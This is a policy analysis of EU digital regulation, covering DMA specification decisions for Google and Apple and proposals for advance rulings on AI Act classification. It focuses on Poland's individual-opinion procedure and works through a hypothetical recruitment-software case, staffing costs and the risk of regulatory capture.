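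The second Google decision of July 2026, on sharing search data, shows that the Commission can be precise. PPC Land reports that an established search company qualifies if it has run a search engine in the EU for two years and has at least 50,000 monthly users there. It can get data for up to five years, no sooner than seven days after each search, at a price limited by a formula. Google had removed 90% to 100% of unique searches from the data it offered earlier, and almost nobody had used that offer. Search data is easier to specify than the abilities of AI assistants because the same kinds of records recur every day, while those abilities change with each version.

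### Negotiation behind closed doors

Outsiders will also see less of how Google carries out the Android decision than they would have under the draft. The draft would have required Google to supply a public version of every progress report. Google must now do so automatically only for the final report on each feature, and for other reports only if the Commission asks. A competitor that could have spotted a problem in a monthly report may now learn of it after the work is finished.

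The process before the decision was more open. The Commission met competitors and invited public comments on the draft from 27 April to 13 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. It has also promised to publish the measures and its reasoning, without the confidential parts.

Critics have a stronger case against agreements reached without a formal decision. In August 2026 Apple announced new business terms for apps after what it called close collaboration with the Commission. It replaced a fee of €0.50 per installation with a 5% commission on digital sales in apps distributed outside its own store. An app with €100,000 in digital sales and 20,000 chargeable installations would pay €5,000 instead of €10,000, but one with the same sales and 2,000 installations would pay €5,000 instead of €1,000. As Wolters Kluwer's critique points out, there is no reasoned decision that the second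 developer could challenge in court, and other gatekeepers cannot tell which argument persuaded the Commission.

The Commission calls dialogue its main method of enforcing the DMA. Its *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) credits talks with Apple and Google for a tool that moves a user's data between iPhones and Android phones. A formal case might have taken longer to produce the same tool. But several business users told Feasey and colleagues that talking to the Commission was like dealing with a "black box", because they never learned what it did with their information. The Commission could keep its enforcement talks private while they last and publish a short explanation of its legal view at the end.

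The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a critic of the DMA, wants the Commission to use specification more often. It also objects that the Commission can specify the other gatekeeper duties, in Article 5, only when a company has tried to get around the rules. A gatekeeper that is unsure what Article 5 requires may therefore have to test the limits to get a formal answer. Extending Article 8(3) to these duties would remove that problem, but only if the Commission had the staff to respond.

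Specification has not ended the dispute with Google. The measures are binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), so the Commission can still fine Google if it does not comply. On 28 September, Google asked the General Court to annul the Android decision. It is also contesting the search decision, according to Sood's *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (2026). If the court takes two years over the Android case, it will rule after both August deadlines, by which Google should have built everything the Commission ordered.

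### When advance rulings have worked

The main differences between the procedures are in the deadline, in who must respect the answer and in how long it lasts:

| Procedure | Time limit | Who must respect the answer | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort letter under Regulation 17 | None | No court or national authority | Until the Commission reopens the file |
| Merger approval | 25 working days, longer for difficult cases | The Commission and national competition authorities | Permanently, for that merger |
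| Binding tariff information | Normally 120 days | Customs authorities in all member states, and the holder | Three years |
| National tax ruling | Depends on the country | That country's tax authority | Depends on the ruling |
| DMA specification decision | Six months | The gatekeeper | Until the Commission changes it |

Merger control and customs rulings have worked best. In both, the applicant can describe a specific event or product, the authority has a deadline, and its answer binds the other authorities that enforce the same rules. Apple's tax rulings also covered a specific arrangement but did not involve the European Commission, which later objected. Comfort letters had neither a deadline nor binding force.

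A system of advance rulings also needs a way to limit the number of requests. Turnover thresholds keep merger cases to a few hundred a year, whereas Regulation 17 gave companies a reason to notify harmless agreements. Customs authorities handle far more requests, but each usually takes less work than a merger, and the published rulings help other importers classify similar goods without requesting their own.

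An authority must be able to correct mistakes without making its rulings useless. False information is a fair reason to withdraw a ruling, because the applicant controls what it discloses. A change of mind by the authority is harder on a company that told the truth, and customs law softens the effect by allowing time to complete existing contracts. A similar period for software would have to be long enough to rebuild a feature, but the authority would need to be able to end it immediately if the product was hurting people.

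## Proposals for pre-clearance of AI products and features

Poland introduced advance rulings for AI in July 2026. Under its law on AI systems, *Ustawa z dnia 3 lipca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (Dziennik Ustaw, 2026), a firm can ask the national AI authority how the AI Act applies to a product it is still planning. The answer, called an individual opinion, is due within 30 days and binds the authority. Most other proposals ask for earlier or clearer answers without specifying who would give them, how quickly or with what legal effect.

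### Rulings, licences and exemptions

The Polish procedure is voluntary, and employers wanted it. In its *Stanowisko Konfederacji Lewiatan do Projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2025), the employers' confederation Konfederacja Lewiatan particularly welcomed the rule that a firm cannot suffer for having followed an opinion before the authority changed it. It also argued, about other parts of the bill, that a national law must not give the authority powers that the AI Act does not provide. A critic could make the same argument against the opinions, because Article 70(8) of the Act mentions guidance and advice but not binding rulings.

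In *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzesentwurf der Bundesregierung zur Durchführung der Verordnung über Künstliche Intelligenz*, Kilian (2026), a board member of the German AI Association, asked the German parliament for a "pre-submission" procedure. It would let a firm discuss an unfinished system with the regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, in confidence and with legal certainty, before any formal assessment. The proposal sets no deadline and does not specify what the firm could rely on if the regulator later changed its position.

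In its negotiating position of June 2023, the European Parliament proposed a compulsory check on classification. A provider that considered its Annex III system harmless would have had to notify the authority and give reasons, and the authority would have had three months to object. A provider that misclassified its system and launched it before the three months were up would have faced a fine. In the final negotiations, lawmakers replaced this procedure with the provider's own written assessment.

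Governments have shown more interest in who enforces the Act than in pre-clearance. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU governments' questions on AI Act amendments query legal gaps, inconsistencies*, reported that they had questions for the Commission about centralised enforcement, the legal weight of a code of practice and the purpose of an EU-level sandbox. The 2026 amendment added no general ruling procedure, and its closest equivalent, the outside assessment under Article 75(1e), covers few systems.

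Some researchers want to require a licence instead. In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2024) proposed that developers should have to prove that a high-risk system is accurate, secure and non-discriminatory before launching it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, made a similar case for the most advanced general-purpose models in *Safe before sale* (2023), using the US regulator of medicines and medical devices as its example.

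Apple's demands concern the DMA, which it wants repealed. It also suggested that the Commission should have to explain its reading of the law before opening an investigation, and should not fine companies for conduct that took place while its own view was still changing. Apple also wants a formal procedure for closing cases in return for commitments. These changes would mostly protect a company that has already launched its product. In Daring Fireball's *The EU Is Reaping What It Sows With the DMA* (June 2024), Gruber complained that the Commission gives no assurances in advance, but he did not propose a procedure for giving them.

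Other industry groups asked for more time. The European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025) warned that standards would arrive too late for start-ups to use them. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) called for a separate, accelerated law to postpone the high-risk duties, with reform to follow. A postponement temporarily exempts everyone, so no official has to examine individual products. However, an official opinion summarised in Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* warned that movable dates could undermine legal certainty and fundamental rights. Lawmakers chose fixed dates, but a firm that did not know in 2026 whether its feature was high-risk still has to find out.

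| Proposal | What it seeks | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Poland's individual opinion | Voluntary ruling | Enacted in July 2026 |
| Kilian's pre-submission procedure | Voluntary consultation | Outline |
| European Parliament's notification, 2023 | Compulsory notice from firms claiming an exemption | Drafted in full, then dropped |
| Malgieri and Pasquale | Compulsory licence for high-risk AI | Academic proposal with criteria |
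| Ada Lovelace Institute | Compulsory approval of the most advanced models | Policy proposal |
| Apple | Protection from fines while the law is unclear | Requests in a consultation |
| DIGITALEUROPE | Postponement for all high-risk systems | Postponement adopted, together with other reforms |

### The design of a ruling

Anyone who drafts a ruling procedure has to make at least eight choices. Poland's are a useful starting point:

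| Choice | Polish law | A possible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Anyone the AI Act covers, or would cover once a plan goes ahead | Small firms first |
| Facts to disclose | A full description of one issue, with the applicant's own legal view | Test results and design documents as well |
| Deadline | 30 days, or 60 for especially complex cases | Longer for questions that need testing |
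| Silence | The applicant's view becomes the opinion | A refund, but no approval |
| Who must respect it | The authority and the bodies it consults | Authorities in every member state |
| Publication | Anonymised, without trade secrets, and marked as current or outdated | A summary before the decision too |
| Fee | 150 złoty, about €35 | More for large companies |
| End | No fixed term, but the authority can change or revoke the opinion | A fixed term and time to adapt |

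Because an opinion also binds the bodies consulted, the authority can widen a firm's protection by asking them to take part. This wider protection could be most valuable for questions about personal data, but it is also most doubtful there, since EU law requires data protection regulators to be independent. In its *Comments of the President of the Polish SA on the draft Act* (2025), Poland's data protection regulator, UODO, asked lawmakers to clarify its position so that it could act independently. The final law gives seats to members chosen by the competition, financial, broadcasting and telecoms regulators, but not by the data protection regulator.

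A Polish opinion also isn't binding abroad, and even one country can have many authorities. The *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) lists different Irish bodies for different products, such as the Health and Safety Authority for lifts. In Germany, KI Bundesverband's *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf* (2026) warned that a company selling AI to schools nationwide might have to deal with 16 state authorities, none of them bound by the federal regulator's guidelines. The law that parliament passed in July, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), leaves AI used by the states' public bodies to state authorities and creates a coordination centre that is supposed to work towards uniform answers.

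Kilian proposed a stronger rule for Germany, under which one authority would lead on an important question and any authority that disagreed would have to explain why. The EU could apply the same idea to rulings by having a national authority send its draft to the others, which would have three weeks to object. Any authority that did not object in time would have to follow the ruling or publish its reasons for departing from it. This would give less certainty than a customs ruling, which binds every member state, but governments might accept it more readily.

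Under the Polish rules, the authority can change or revoke an opinion it finds to be wrong, for example after a new judgment or new Commission guidelines. But it may not change an opinion that has had, or could have, irreversible effects, and the law does not specify whose interests count. A firm might argue that the money it spent on development is an irreversible effect. The restriction mentions changes but not revocation, so the authority could probably still revoke an opinion on a product that was hurting people.

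### The job-application feature, from request to expiry

Suppose the recruitment-software firm is based in Warsaw and wants to list complete applications ahead of incomplete ones. On 1 March 2027 it pays 150 złoty and files a request. It explains that the software checks for a missing certificate and moves incomplete files to the end of the list, where recruiters can still open them. It attaches the results of its trial, in which this ordering cut the interview rate for applicants with a missing certificate from 8% to 2%. The firm argues that the feature performs a narrow procedural task and is therefore exempt.

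It cannot use the same request to ask what error rate is "appropriate", because a request may deal with only one issue. It also has to wait 30 days before filing another.

The authority treats the case as especially complex and answers on 30 April. The answer would probably be unfavourable. According to Cuatrecasas, the Commission's draft guidelines treat analysing and filtering job applications as a "high-risk continuum" when the analysis may restrict access to jobs. The company's own trial shows that the order does restrict access.

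The firm still has seven months before the high-risk duties begin. It redesigns the software to ask applicants for missing certificates without changing the order, then files a second request on 10 May. The authority agrees on 9 June that the new version is exempt. By then the firm has spent 300 złoty in fees and waited 100 days from its first request. It launches in September.

In January 2028 the firm replaces the underlying language model. The opinion still applies, because the request described what the software does and did not depend on a particular model. In June the firm adds a function that closes an application if the certificate does not arrive within seven days. The opinion does not cover this function, which excludes people from consideration for a job, so the firm must request another opinion or treat the product as high-risk. Meanwhile, it has found customers in Germany, where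 the authority is free to disagree with the Polish authority.

In March 2029 the Polish authority publishes a general explanation that software evaluates candidates if it judges whether their documents are good enough. The firm's software does this when it rejects an illegible certificate, so the authority declares the opinion expired. The firm is safe from penalties in Poland for the 18 months in which it relied on the opinion, but the law gives it no time to adapt, so it must immediately switch the feature off or meet all the high-risk requirements. A six-month transition period would solve this, provided that the authority could end it early if the software was harming applicants.

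### Software that changes every week

A firm that updates its product weekly will release eight new versions during a 60-day review, so the ruling may cover a version that nobody uses any more.

The need to review product changes has already caused trouble in the United States. In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gave the lender Upstart a no-action letter, a statement that it did not intend to take action against the company over a specified practice. Upstart used machine learning and unusual data, such as a borrower's education, to decide on loans. The bureau issued a new letter in 2020, but in 2022 Upstart asked to end it early because it wanted to add many new variables to its model without waiting for the bureau to review them.

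Unlike that letter, which depended on the details of the model, a ruling on classification need not depend on them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that whether a system is high-risk depends on its field of use, not its architecture. A tool that ranks job applicants still does that after many updates. The ruling can therefore describe the product's purpose, its users and how they use the output, and remain valid until one of these changes.

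A ruling on performance needs an additional condition. The authority could accept a testing method and an error limit, and require the firm to repeat the test after each major update. If wrong flags for any group of applicants rose above 5%, the ruling would stop applying until the firm fixed the problem. This works less well for a general office assistant that can gain a new use with every update. It might start by summarising emails and be comparing job applicants a month later, which would make the ruling on its purpose out of date.

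### Too few officials

Suppose authorities across the EU receive 2,000 requests a year and each takes 120 hours. That makes 240,000 hours of work. If an official works 1,500 hours a year, the authorities need 160 officials. With only 40, they can decide 500 requests a year, which leaves 1,500 waiting. If the same number of requests arrives the next year, the queue grows to 3,000.

Existing teams are small and have other work. Kilian reports that the German bill provided 43 posts at the Bundesnetzagentur for all its AI Act tasks, including 33.2 for specialist work, and that Spain's agency has about 55 staff. In its November 2025 proposal for the amendment, the European Commission estimated that the AI Office would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff for its new duties, 15 of whom could come from other departments.

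The bill before the Bundestag put the yearly cost of the specialist staff at €3,678,000, or about €110,000 per post. At that rate, 160 officials would cost nearly €18 million a year, or almost €9,000 per request. A €35 fee would cover less than 0.5% of the cost of a request. A much higher fee would discourage the small firms that most need an answer, so taxpayers or large companies would have to pay most of it.

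Poland's rule on silence prevents a queue, but in this example all 1,500 requests that nobody had time to read would succeed. If one in five of those applicants was wrong about the law, 300 products would get a ruling they should not have. The Polish IT chamber PIIT (2025) had doubted that commission members with jobs at other agencies could keep up with the technology or settle questions that set a precedent. The final law still has other regulators choose four members, who are not paid for this work. It would be safer if silence protected the firm only from fines, and only until the authority answers, so that the authority could still order changes to a harmful product.

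Officials could also reduce the workload by sorting the requests first. Suppose 1,600 of the 2,000 are simple classification questions that take 20 hours each, and only 400 need the full 120 hours. The total falls to 80,000 hours, or work for 54 officials instead of 160. Published rulings should reduce repeated questions, and software could help with the easy ones. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026) describes a web-based tool that takes practitioners through the Act's classification rules, built partly to study how people without legal training apply them. A firm could be required to use such a tool before filing a request, which would at least show the official where the firm got stuck.

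### Selective disclosure and capture

A firm can get a favourable answer by leaving out an awkward fact. The recruitment-software firm might say that its feature sorts applications by completeness, without mentioning that employers can define a complete application as one that lists a degree from a particular university.

If a ruling covers only the facts in the request, a firm that omits a relevant fact is unprotected, but this deters omissions only if someone compares the request with the product. Each year, the authority could inspect a random 5% of the products that have a ruling. It could also require firms to keep the version they described, so that inspectors can see what has changed.

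Capture is harder to detect. As in a sandbox, officials may grow too sympathetic to the firms they advise. Kilian reports that some firms avoid sandboxes because they fear attracting a supervisor's attention, and proposes a separate team whose success would depend on how many firms complete the programme. The separation is sensible, but judging the team by completions would reward officials for letting firms through. An authority that judged its ruling team in the same way would get too many favourable rulings. It could instead check how many rulings still looked correct after an inspection or a court case.

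Industry has also sought more influence over the authorities. The Digital Poland Association wanted business organisations and academics on the Polish commission, according to Poland Insight. The final law gives them no seats, although the chair can invite experts to advise. This is a reasonable compromise for a body that issues rulings, because a company's competitor or customer might otherwise help decide its case. A German industry statement, *Stellungnahme zum Durchführungsgesetz der KI-Verordnung*, argued that imposing sanctions should be only a secondary task for supervisors. Firms might then speak more openly, but they would have less to fear from giving an incomplete account.

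### Affected people and competitors

In a ruling procedure, the firm and the authority discuss a product that will mostly affect other people. Those people, such as job applicants, do not know about the request, and competitors cannot correct the firm if it describes the market wrongly.

Outsiders can contribute evidence that a company does not supply, as Upstart's case shows. In 2019 the CFPB published results supplied by the company, in which its model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, compared loan offers for hypothetical borrowers who differed only in where they had studied. It found that a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, would have paid almost $3,500 more over five years on a $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University. Upstart disputed the method. Both findings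 could be true, because a model can help borrowers on average and still treat some of them worse. An authority that gets evidence only from the company is likely to learn mainly about the average effect.

Poland publishes its opinions after the decision. Lawmakers could add a two-week comment period before the decision, in which the authority publishes an anonymous summary and invites comments from the public, trade unions and equality bodies. This would take up nearly half of a 30-day deadline and might reveal an unreleased feature to competitors. It would be easier to justify for systems that affect jobs, credit or public benefits than for questions about labelling AI images. People who learn of a problem later should also be able to ask the authority to reopen the decision.

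In September 2023 more than a hundred civil-society organisations asked EU lawmakers to remove the exemption that such a ruling would often confirm, and to treat every use on the high-risk list as high-risk. This would also have given firms certainty and settled most of the questions about sorting job applications. But software that only copies names into a database would have had to meet the same requirements as software that ranks applicants.

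### General guidance or later judgment

If many firms have the same question, publishing one answer takes less work than issuing hundreds of rulings. The European Commission's 2025 proposal listed twelve sets of guidelines, including guidelines on substantial modifications and the high-risk requirements. Kilian also wants the Bundesnetzagentur to issue regular circulars on AI, as Germany's financial regulator does for banks. These would explain how the regulator interprets important terms and would bind its own officials. KI Bundesverband asked for standard templates that authorities would accept as proof of compliance. The German chambers of commerce (DIHK) say the test is whether a business can comply without expensive outside advice.

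Circulars and templates would probably help more small firms than a ruling procedure would, because a firm can use them without describing its plans to anyone. They are less useful for unusual products, and the regulator can only write them for questions it knows about. It can learn about those questions from requests for rulings. If twenty firms ask about sorting by completeness, the regulator should answer the first few individually and then write a circular.

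ICLE opposes making AI a separate category of service under the DMA. It argues that generative AI is too young for anyone to know which services will matter, and would rather wait for evidence and examine competition problems case by case. The argument is about market power, not safety, but it partly applies to early rulings too. Rulings are easier to correct than laws, but if an authority approves one design for an AI agent in 2027, other firms may copy it because it is legally safe, even if a better one appears.

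### From classification to frontier models

The case for a voluntary ruling is strongest for narrow questions of classification, because an official can answer them from a description of the product and other firms can use the answer. One example, from the ADAPT Centre's list of open questions, is what counts as profiling when it is part of more complex processing. Even the Commission's draft guidelines cover only whether a system is high-risk, not whether it meets the requirements, as datalawgy notes in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

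Approving a whole product is a much larger task. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) explains that accuracy is only one of many requirements for high-risk systems. An authority would also have to examine the training data, documentation, human oversight and cybersecurity, repeating much of the provider's own assessment. It could more easily rule on one step at a time. For example, it could confirm before the tests begin that 400 foreign certificates are enough to measure the error rate for that group. The firm would still have to pass the test, but would not have to fear that an inspector would later reject the method.

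Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, raise a different problem because they have no single purpose. Approving one would mean predicting everything users might do with it, including uses nobody has thought of. Voluntary rulings also suit these models badly, because developers with worrying test results would not ask for one, and those that got one would have less reason to keep looking for dangers.

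A compulsory licence would solve the first of these problems and involve far fewer applicants, although each review would take longer. If 15 developers each released four models a year and each review took 3,000 hours, the authority would need 120 officials, more than twice the number the Commission requested for the AI Office's new duties. To keep developers looking for dangers, the licence would have to leave them liable for harm and require them to report new risks. The authority would also need the power to suspend the licence within days, so a developer would know that it may launch its model but not how long it may keep it on the market.
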